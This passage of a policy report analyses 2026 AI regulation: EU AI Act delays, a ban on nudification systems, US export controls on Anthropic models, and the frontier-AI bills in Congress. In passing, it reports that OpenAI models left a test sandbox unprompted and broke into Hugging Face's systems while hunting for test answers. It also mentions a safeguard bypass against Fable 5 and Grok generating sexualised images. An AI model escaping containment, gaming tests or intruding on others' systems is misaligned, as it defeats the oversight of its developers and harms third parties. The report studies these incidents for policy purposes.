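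Parliament and the Council both rejected the mechanism. They worried that nobody would know when the rules would take effect, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament's committees chose fixed dates "to ensure predictability and legal certainty", according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The lawmakers kept the Commission's latest possible dates and dropped everything that could have brought the duties forward, which gave companies certainty but removed the chance of earlier protection for job applicants and patients.

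The lawmakers' objection was reasonable, given how the trigger worked. The Commission writes the guidelines and would also have judged whether companies had enough support, so it could have postponed the duties by being slow. Six months is short notice for a company that has to test a product, document it and perhaps have it certified. The bank capital buffer works better because its main indicator is a published ratio and increases come with longer notice. It is easier to use a trigger to lift a duty than to impose one, unless companies can see the condition approaching.

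Fixed dates are certain only if lawmakers leave them alone, and the amendment changed dates that companies had treated as fixed. The preamble tells the Commission to have standards and other support ready in good time, but the law sets no consequence if it doesn't. If the standards are late again, the duties will apply without them in December 2027 unless the EU passes another law. The Commission's proposal had the same weakness, because its latest dates would have applied whether or not the standards were ready.

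### A scandal during the negotiations

The Commission's proposal contained no new bans. Five weeks after it was published, in late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly, and some showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and X restricted the feature in January. On 26 January the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act.

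The Council added a ban to its position on 13 March, and Parliament's committees backed a similar one five days later. The preamble refers to the spread of "nudification" apps and an urgent need to prohibit them, without mentioning Grok. But the Commission's text contained no ban, and both institutions backed one within 11 weeks of the scandal, so the ban and the scandal are very likely connected.

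The Grok scandal made a known problem hard to ignore, much as ChatGPT had done for general-purpose models. An app that undressed women in photographs had caused an outcry in 2019, and in September 2023, while negotiators were working on the AI Act, boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used such an app on more than 20 girls. The 2024 Act nevertheless dealt with deepfakes mainly by requiring people to label them, which does little for the person pictured. A separate 2024 directive told governments to make publishing such images a crime, but it targeted the people who made and shared them.

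The new text bans systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material, with an exception for lawful purposes such as criminal investigations. The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons, or edits that expose no more of the body, such as changing the background.

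The ban applies to developers whose systems are intended to make such material. It also applies to developers of general systems if users can predictably and repeatedly get such material from them, without significant technical modification, because the developer has not put reasonable safeguards in place. Someone who uses a system breaks the ban only by using it to make such material.

A developer may, for example, sell an image generator that it trains to refuse requests for nude pictures of real people, if it also filters the output and fixes weaknesses that users report. The sale is lawful even if a determined user occasionally gets round the safeguards, but that user breaks the law. If anyone can get such pictures with an ordinary request and the developer does nothing about it, the system is illegal. Developers who break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover,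 whichever is higher.

Lawmakers left open the hardest question of how good the safeguards have to be. The preamble suggests measures such as refusal training and content filters and says they should match the state of the art, so what counts as adequate will change as the technology does. The EU's AI Office will decide what is adequate in many cases, because the amendment gives it sole responsibility for most AI systems built into very large online platforms, including X.

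The ban needed a new law because only Parliament and the Council can change the Act's list of banned practices. The Commission must review the list regularly but cannot add to it. The amendment was already going through both institutions, so negotiators could add a ban without waiting for a new proposal. The text became law about seven months after the scandal began and took effect about 11 months after it began, with no exemption for systems already on the market. The rules for general-purpose models took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's release. A separate proposal made at the end of January might have become law by late September if it had moved as fast as the omnibus, but the omnibus moved that fast because of the August deadline.

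### Deregulation or an overdue correction?

Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, called the Commission's proposal "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech", Euronews reported. The charge of deregulation has some support. The Commission estimated that the changes would save businesses and public administrations between €297 million and €433 million, but its explanatory memorandum did not quantify the harm that people might suffer while protection was delayed. The Commission expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights because the substance of the high-risk requirements stayed the same, but this overlooks people whom a biased recruitment tool rejects before those requirements apply.

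The Commission also skipped a full impact assessment, saying that the changes were technical and that there were no alternatives worth comparing. But Parliament and the Council compared at least two ways of setting the dates and rejected the Commission's choice.

The claim about Big Tech is weaker. Many high-risk systems come from smaller software firms and device makers, and the extra relief went to medium-sized companies. Large developers gained from the delay if they sold high-risk systems, but their duties for general-purpose models continued.

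Supporters of the delay argued that it was unfair to hold companies to requirements that nobody had yet explained in detail. The law firm Cooley describes "genuine legal uncertainty" about how to show compliance. McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said the aim was to extend some deadlines while keeping the Act's structure, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. His colleague Arba Kokalari more readily described it as a retreat, telling Parliament that lawmakers were "pressing the pause button" and cutting red tape.

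The charge of deregulation applies more to the Commission's proposal than to the final law. The Commission wanted to drop companies' duty to support their staff's knowledge of AI. It also wanted to stop requiring developers to register systems that were on the list of high-risk uses but that the developers had judged not to be high-risk. Lawmakers kept both duties in a lighter form, restored a stricter test for using sensitive personal data to correct bias, and added the image ban. But they did not shorten the delay or limit the exemption for products sold before the new dates.

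## The United States in 2026: rules for frontier AI written during incidents

In 2026 the United States, unlike the EU, had no law on frontier AI (the most capable models) to amend at the federal level, and the White House did not want strict rules for the companies that make these models. In June the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. The Trump administration acted through an executive order, a letter to one company and a voluntary accord with six. Members of Congress wrote several bills, but none had become law by early December.

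### A voluntary approach, July 2025 to June 2026

In July 2025, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation" and declared that "AI is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, describes the plan's security measures as export controls on AI hardware, voluntary cooperation with industry, and testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). President Trump had already revoked President Biden's 2023 order, ending developers' duty to report on their largest models.

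The administration also tried to stop the states from filling the gap with their own laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the White House tried again with an executive order in December 2025 and recommendations to Congress in March 2026, while the states kept passing laws.

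In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks the announcement had a marked effect on the administration. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he notes that officials had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI and dealing with AI mainly by trying to override state laws.

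Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, about two months after the announcement. It told agencies to strengthen their own computer systems and set up a clearinghouse for information on AI and cybersecurity. It also gave national security officials 60 days, until 1 August, to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" and to arrange for developers to give the government access to them for 30 days before release. Developers could decline, and the order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so the first rule written after Mythos Preview put no new duty on the companies.

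### The export-control letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the model's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Three days after the release, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, told Anthropic by letter that it would need a licence before sharing Fable 5 or its sister model Mythos 5 with any foreign national, including its own foreign employees.

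The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require licences for sending sensitive goods, software and technology abroad. Under its regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. The department can impose a new requirement on one company by sending it an "is informed" letter, as it did in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's sales of AI chips to China. Congress exempted these controls from the usual duty to publish a draft and invite comments, and from most court review. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

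Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut down both models for everyone. The measure was aimed at foreigners, but it also cut off American customers without notice.

Spencer Fane traces the letter to a finding by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and obtained hacking help that the safeguards were meant to block. Anthropic replied that weaker models had done the same in its own tests. Over 80 executives from security firms argued in an open letter that the government had exaggerated the danger.

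Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, withdrew the controls almost 20 days later. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and CAISI had judged the new safeguard "extraordinarily strong". The company also agreed to:

- look for security risks and report malicious use of its models;
- give the government access to its frontier models before release;
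- share information quickly when somebody found a way round its safeguards;
- set aside computing power for joint research;
- work towards a security standard for the whole industry.

Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". He did not define the circumstances or set out a way to appeal. The terms bound only Anthropic. Other developers had reason to be careful, but they could not tell from the terms what would bring a similar letter. After a request from the government, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers.

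### OpenAI's disclosure in July

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, had got out of a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and research tools. Nobody had instructed the models to do this. They were searching for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and began to contain it before learning that OpenAI was responsible.

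The rules the government improvised in June did not fit this incident well. Executive Order 14409 and the Anthropic terms both dealt mainly with what happens before a model goes on sale. The OpenAI models caused damage while the company was still testing, and one of them was not on sale. A reviewer given the prototype 30 days before its release would probably have seen it too late.

The order's 60-day deadline also passed on 1 August without any public confirmation that the review framework existed. Part of the work was classified, so officials may have made more progress than they announced, but companies could not plan around a framework they had not seen.

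### The case for speed and the senators' objection

The government had good reasons to act quickly in June. Anyone with an account could use Fable 5, and an attack can't be undone. No statute gave any agency the power to take a dangerous AI model off the market, and the voluntary review was ten days old. Export law was one of the few tools that could take effect the same evening. In under three weeks, using it also got the government better safeguards and a promise of early access to future models, which officials could only request under the executive order.

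Export controls were badly matched to the danger, though, because they sort people by nationality, and a way around a model's safeguards works for an American criminal as well as for a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check passports in 90 minutes, it could have complied with the letter and left the weakness open to every American user. Removing two models also gave little protection if weaker models could do the same things. The government did not publish a technical case that would let outsiders judge whether Anthropic or the department was right.

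On 3 August five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, wrote to Lutnick and other officials. They accepted that the government had to act, citing the OpenAI incident as proof that it "cannot be passive as these capabilities emerge", but called the way it had acted "ad hoc and unpredictable". They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days explaining what standards officials use to decide whether a model is too dangerous, which agencies decide and under which laws, and how a company can challenge the decision. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated failure of safeguards from a dangerous new ability. They worried that customers who could lose an American model overnight would switch to Chinese models that they can download and keep.

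Both sides could be right about June. The department may have had to choose between using a clumsy power and doing nothing. That would explain the 90 minutes better than it explains the vague terms of the withdrawal, which officials had almost 20 days to write. They could have included criteria for using the power again.

### From a June draft to a July bill

Two days after Trump signed the executive order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. They wanted comments before introducing a formal bill, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish a safety framework explaining how they judge and limit catastrophic risk.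 Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft also contained a voluntary testing programme and a duty to disclose mass layoffs related to AI, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes.

Most of the criticism concerned pre-emption, the displacement of state laws by a federal one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would suspend for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use. The draft would have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", although the draft did not distinguish this from pre-emption. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation,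 called the idea a "generational mistake".

The draft had trouble with both parties. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The Democrats who lead their party's House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft within hours because it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" (*House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI*, 2026). Bullock thought it was the best federal framework proposed so far, but that it restricted state laws so much that it would do more harm than good unless Congress changed it.

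Obernolte and Trahan introduced a much shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It kept the part of the draft about frontier models, dropped most of the rest, narrowed the pre-emption clause and added an emergency power to stop a model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay by a supporter of the draft, describes the seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress on any subject.

The July text sorts developers into three sizes. The sums of money below cover the previous three years and include affiliated companies.

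| Developer | Who counts | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
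| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Also hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

An auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. A verifier judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), they are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. Catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, would license the verifiers and write the detailed rules. Verifiers could be sued only for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury.

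Supporters liked this arrangement because it leaves the technical tests to organisations that can change them. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". The bill still fixes some numbers, including a compute threshold that the Under Secretary would have to review every two years but could only raise. Only Congress could lower it, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing.

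The OpenAI disclosure came two days before the bill. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the bill, called it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The sponsors had already planned to include incident reporting, so the disclosure gave them an argument for the bill more than an idea for its text. On the same day Ted Lieu, one of the Democrats who had rejected the June draft, proposed a rival approach with Republican support. His proposal would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

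The FRONTIER Act would have made the June episode more orderly, if Fable 5 used enough computing to count as a frontier model. The commerce secretary would have had to find that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, put the facts and reasons in writing, and state the criteria for lifting the order. Those requirements address several of the senators' questions. But the standard is high, and the department might not have been able to show that a single way around Fable 5's safeguards threatened 50 lives or $1 billion.

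### The autumn and three stronger bills

Congress did not vote on the FRONTIER Act before the November elections. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but by mid-September none had reached the floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*) described the window for action before the elections as "essentially shut", although a few senators were still trying. The senators' draft would have legally required AI companies to take reasonable precautions (a duty of care), let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

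Companies also had drafts ready. In October *Politico* published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that the bill might make stopping the release of a dangerous model even harder legally, and that a weak law could keep Congress from passing a stronger one later. Congress could indeed lose interest after passing a law, as it did for years after Sarbanes-Oxley.

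Lawmakers' proposals became tougher after the elections. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of AI safety legislation (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). About two weeks later they released a draft, the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. Trahan had meanwhile revised the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte was no longer a formal sponsor, though she was still talking to him.

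*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three in Transformer, a newsletter that welcomes strong regulation. The table adds the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

| Bill | Main duties | Regulator | Power to block a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Safety frameworks and audits; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | New Under Secretary in the Commerce Department | Emergency order, if catastrophe is imminent | Overrides some |
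| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification, but no binding federal safety standards | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Yes | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Federal safety standards; government testers inside companies; liability for harm that models do unprompted | New regulator in the Commerce Department, with powers for CAISI | Yes, if the commerce secretary finds the danger unacceptable | Leaves stronger laws in place |
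| MONITOR Act | Independent verification and a licence for each advanced model | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Yes, because release needs approval | Leaves stronger laws in place |

The bills differ most on who should test the models. The SAFE draft would have government staff test a model before a company used it internally and before it sold it. That would have covered the OpenAI prototype. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act leave the testing to independent organisations, which spares the government from hiring scarce experts but makes it depend on the organisations' judgement.

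The SAFE draft is also the first of the bills to deal with how fast AI improves. It would let CAISI require developers to limit how quickly their models' abilities grow, or the resources they put into development, and to keep people meaningfully in charge. Hashim and colleagues read this as letting CAISI ban AI research that AI systems carry out entirely on their own.

Most of the SAFE draft would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. AI policy can change a lot in that time. Eighteen months before the draft appeared, the White House had not yet published its AI Action Plan. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, so for more than a year the government could stop a model but would have few of the ordinary rules that might make stopping it unnecessary. The delay would leave time to explain the new duties before they apply, which was a problem in the EU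 when standards came late.

The MONITOR Act would go furthest in turning the government's informal practice into law. The June order disclaimed any licensing, but by December Hashim and colleagues were describing a licence for every release as a formal version of what the administration was already doing. Under a statute, though, a company refused a licence would know which law applied.

These bills will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats will control.

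### The White House accord

While Congress was drafting legislation, the administration negotiated a voluntary accord on AI safety. Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The companies made four commitments but set no dates.

The dates came on 3 December, after the companies met the government's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), by 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim"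 to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The accord works faster than any of the bills. Companies are to have auditors 93 days after signing it, whereas the July FRONTIER Act would have given them at least a year after the law passed. But the government has set no date by which the auditors must finish, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. The accord also covers only the six companies that signed it, which do not include Microsoft or Amazon. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to publish a version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and could not hire an auditor with a financial interest in the company or make the fee depend on the result.

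### The state laws, and whether they helped

Three states passed laws on frontier AI before or during these events. California was first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it applies from January 2027. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* noted, about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

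American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California requires every frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new model, and to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework. California's law protects employees who report dangers, and state officials must review its definitions every year. New York allows only 72 hours for incident reports and has created an office inside its financial regulator to supervise developers.

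These laws did little to steady the federal response in the summer of 2026. California's was the only one that developers already had to follow on 12 June, and it gave the state no power to stop a model's release. Officials could use it to learn what Anthropic had promised to do about dangerous abilities, but not to decide whether Fable 5 should stay on sale that evening. Federal officials relied on an export statute because it gave them the power to act. Italy's regulator had similarly used privacy law against ChatGPT in 2023.

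California's reporting duty would probably not have covered the OpenAI incident either. The state counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the intrusion at Hugging Face injured nobody. A model deceiving its developer also counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could dispute whether cheating on a test does. Lawmakers wrote the definition before anybody had seen an incident like this one. The July FRONTIER Act used nearly the same list but dropped the injury condition, so any loss of control over a frontier model would have to be reported.

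State laws helped federal lawmakers more than they helped officials in an emergency. The June draft used California's $500 million threshold, and both federal texts used California's definition of a catastrophe as more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Obernolte and Trahan could produce a bill in seven weeks partly because the states had already argued over much of the wording. Romano complains that when Congress writes financial laws in a crisis, it adopts whatever proposal is at hand. In this case the proposals at hand dealt with frontier AI, and one had already become law and been in force for six months.

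The American Enterprise Institute's report supports the states' choice to begin with transparency, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The events of 2026 only partly fit that argument. Officials can hold a company to a published framework, but both incidents called for decisions within hours or days, and transparency rules do not determine who makes those decisions.

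The incidents did improve the political standing of the state laws. In June the leading federal draft would have displaced the core of all three. By December none of the three main federal bills would override stronger state rules, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". This change leaves developers with the overlapping duties that the July bill's sponsors had hoped to avoid. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte quoted one sponsor, Scott Peters, in favour of uniform standards instead of fifty different sets. The change also makes California's next decisions more important. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the first year of California's law, expect the state's choices in carrying it out to affect AI rules across the country and abroad.

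## Delegated acts: updating the EU AI Act without a new law

The EU needed a new law to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties and ban systems that make intimate images without consent, and the process took eight months. The Commission can change some other parts of the Act, including the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk, by adopting a delegated act, which becomes binding unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission was considering an update to the threshold in the summer of 2025 but had apparently not adopted one by early December 2026.

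### How far a delegated act can go

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets lawmakers authorise the Commission to supplement or amend "certain non-essential elements" of a law. Lawmakers must define the purpose, content, scope and duration of that power and settle the essential elements themselves.

The treaty does not define "essential", but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, gave some guidance in a 2012 case about sea patrols. The Council had supplemented a border law with rules on stopping ships and searching people, without going through the full legislative procedure. The court annulled the rules because such powers involve political choices that only lawmakers may make.

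Under the AI Act, a delegated act goes through five steps:

1. Commission officials draft the act and consult experts whom the member governments choose.
2. The Commission normally publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.
3. The Commission adopts the act and sends it to Parliament and the Council at the same time.
4. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can add another three months. They can shorten the wait if both tell the Commission that they will not object.
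5. If neither objects, the act appears in the Official Journal and takes effect.

Parliament and the Council can reject a delegated act but cannot rewrite it. To object, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, 361 out of 720, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against the objection. The Council needs 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts. Most of the powers in the AI Act run for five years from August 2024 and then renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

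The Act limits the time for objections but not the time for drafting, so the total varies a lot. The Commission sent experts its draft rules on counting gas and nuclear power as sustainable investments on 31 December 2021, and the rules entered into force seven months later. Rules that give researchers access to data from large online platforms took 30 months from the call for evidence to taking effect. The Commission asked for evidence in April 2023, published a draft in October 2024 and adopted the rules in July 2025, and they took effect that October. A delegated act is therefore not always faster than a law that Parliament and the Council want to pass quickly.

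### What the Commission can change in the AI Act

The 2026 amendment, which the European Commission had proposed, extended the list of delegated powers. The main ones are now:

| Part of the Act | What the Commission can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| List of high-risk uses (Article 7) | Add, modify or remove uses | New uses must belong to one of eight areas |
| Exemptions from that list (Article 6) | Add, modify or delete the conditions for an exemption | Overall protection must not fall |
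| Systemic-risk threshold (Article 51) | Raise or lower the number; add benchmarks and indicators | Changes must reflect the state of the art |
| Criteria for designating models (Article 52) | Specify and update them | Only the Commission's own criteria change, not the resulting duties |
| Documentation and certification (Articles 11, 43, 47 and 53) | Update the technical annexes; require outside checks for more high-risk systems | For outside checks, certifiers must have enough capacity |
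| Product duties that overlap with other EU laws (Article 2, new in 2026) | Limit the AI Act's version of the duty | The other law must protect people at least as well |
| Types of AI that certifiers can seek approval to assess (Article 30, new in 2026) | Add, withdraw or move types | Changes must follow technical or scientific progress |

The Commission can use delegated acts to add high-risk uses only within the eight existing areas, such as employment, education and essential services, and only if the new uses are at least as risky as those already listed. It could probably add software that screens tenants, because housing is close to the essential services already covered. A companion chatbot for teenagers has no obvious place in any of the areas, so regulating it as high-risk would probably need a new law, however dangerous it turned out to be. The Commission can also remove a use if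 it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it does not lower overall protection.

The Commission cannot use delegated acts to change the Act's definitions, its list of banned practices, its fines or the dates its duties begin. Nor can it generally rewrite the core duties, such as risk management for high-risk systems or safety testing for the most capable models. The new power over products is a partial exception. For example, if EU toy law already required the same risk assessment as the AI Act, the Commission could exempt makers of smart toys from the AI Act's assessment. It must adopt the first such rules by 2 August 2027. For AI in machinery, the Commission can now set the AI safety requirements through delegated acts under the machinery law (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

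Article 112 requires the Commission to review the AI Act at set times, but the law stays in force whatever the review finds. Every year, the Commission must consider whether the bans and the list of high-risk uses need changes. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must consider whether the list needs new areas. Delegated acts cannot add a ban or a new area, so the Commission has to propose a law if it thinks either is necessary.

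### An update under discussion since 2025

The Commission does not appear to have used any of its delegated powers under the AI Act by early December 2026, although it had identified a problem with the 10^25 FLOP threshold by 2025. A spokesperson told Pinsent Masons that year that many models had probably passed the threshold, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. He added that the Commission should adjust the threshold over time and supplement it with measures of capability.

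That July, Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans in September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal Commission note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update. The threshold in the European Union's *Article 51* was still 10^25 in September.

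Under that article, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to change the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. This makes updating the threshold a duty, but nobody has defined when an update is necessary. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for an update but doesn't specify how much progress would require one.

The Commission's top priority in the note was an implementing act on enforcement. Such acts set uniform conditions for applying a law without amending it. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes the draft, which covers how officials would test general-purpose models, choose independent experts and conduct proceedings that could end in fines. The Commission gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which would matter most for a dangerous model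 trained with little compute.

### A capable model below the threshold

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 a company releases a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, 40% of the threshold. Independent testers then find that it performs as well as models trained with several times the threshold.

The Act does not presume that this model poses systemic risk. But the legal test is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, and compute is only evidence of them, so on a strict reading the company would still have to notify the Commission. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the deadline as two weeks after a model meets the conditions, or after the developer expects it to. Without official benchmarks, though, the company can plausibly argue that it did not know its model qualified.

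The Commission can, on its own initiative, designate the model as posing systemic risk. It would consider the model's size, training data, test results and number of users, among other criteria. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The company could ask for a reassessment after six months.

The Commission can also act on a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of independent experts, which is a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert does not oblige the Commission to act. The panel was in place by November 2026, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). With or without an alert, officials can require documents and test the model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models,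 block market access*, reports that the Commission can now also restrict a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

A delegated act would change the test for every model. The table assumes officials notice the model within a month, take three months to investigate it and would need four months to draft a delegated act. It also assumes the panel would need an extra month to prepare an alert. The Act sets none of these times.

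| Route | Earliest result | Time after release | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation on the Commission's own initiative | 1 June 2027 | 4 months | This one |
| Designation after a panel alert | 1 July 2027 | 5 months | This one |
| Delegated act, no extension | 1 October 2027 | 8 months | All that meet the new test |
| Delegated act, objection period extended | 1 January 2028 | 11 months | All that meet the new test |

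Designation is faster than a delegated act because Parliament and the Council have no period in which to object. An alert could be faster still if the Commission had overlooked the model. But officials would have to repeat the work for each new model, while a delegated act would cover later models automatically. If the drafting went as slowly as it did for the rules on platform data, the new threshold would arrive in the autumn of 2029.

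Changing the threshold alone would not solve the problem. To include this model, the Commission would have to lower the threshold below 4 × 10^24, which would also add many weaker models. The main pressure is to raise it, because so many models are passing 10^25. Raising it to 10^26 would remove most of those models from the presumption and still leave this one out.

Adding a test of ability under the same power would work better. The Commission could presume systemic risk when a model comes close to the best models on an agreed set of tasks. This comparison would keep pace with the technology, whereas a fixed score would need another delegated act, and several more months, each time it became outdated.

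### How well compute measures ability

Compute is still the easiest measure to know early, because companies reserve chips long before training begins. Test results come later and can mislead, since a model may score well on questions that were in its training data. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that a company can rebut a mistaken presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model's capabilities do not pose such a risk.

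The case against using compute to measure models' capabilities has become stronger. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that outsiders had typically overestimated training compute.

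Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that took 10^25 FLOP to train at the end of 2023 could be matched three years later with about 3.7 × 10^23, or 1/27 of the threshold. A fixed threshold would then leave out more and more models as capable as those that prompted lawmakers to set it. The same progress lets developers with more compute build far stronger models, so the threshold can be too high to cover some dangerous models and too low to single out the most capable ones.

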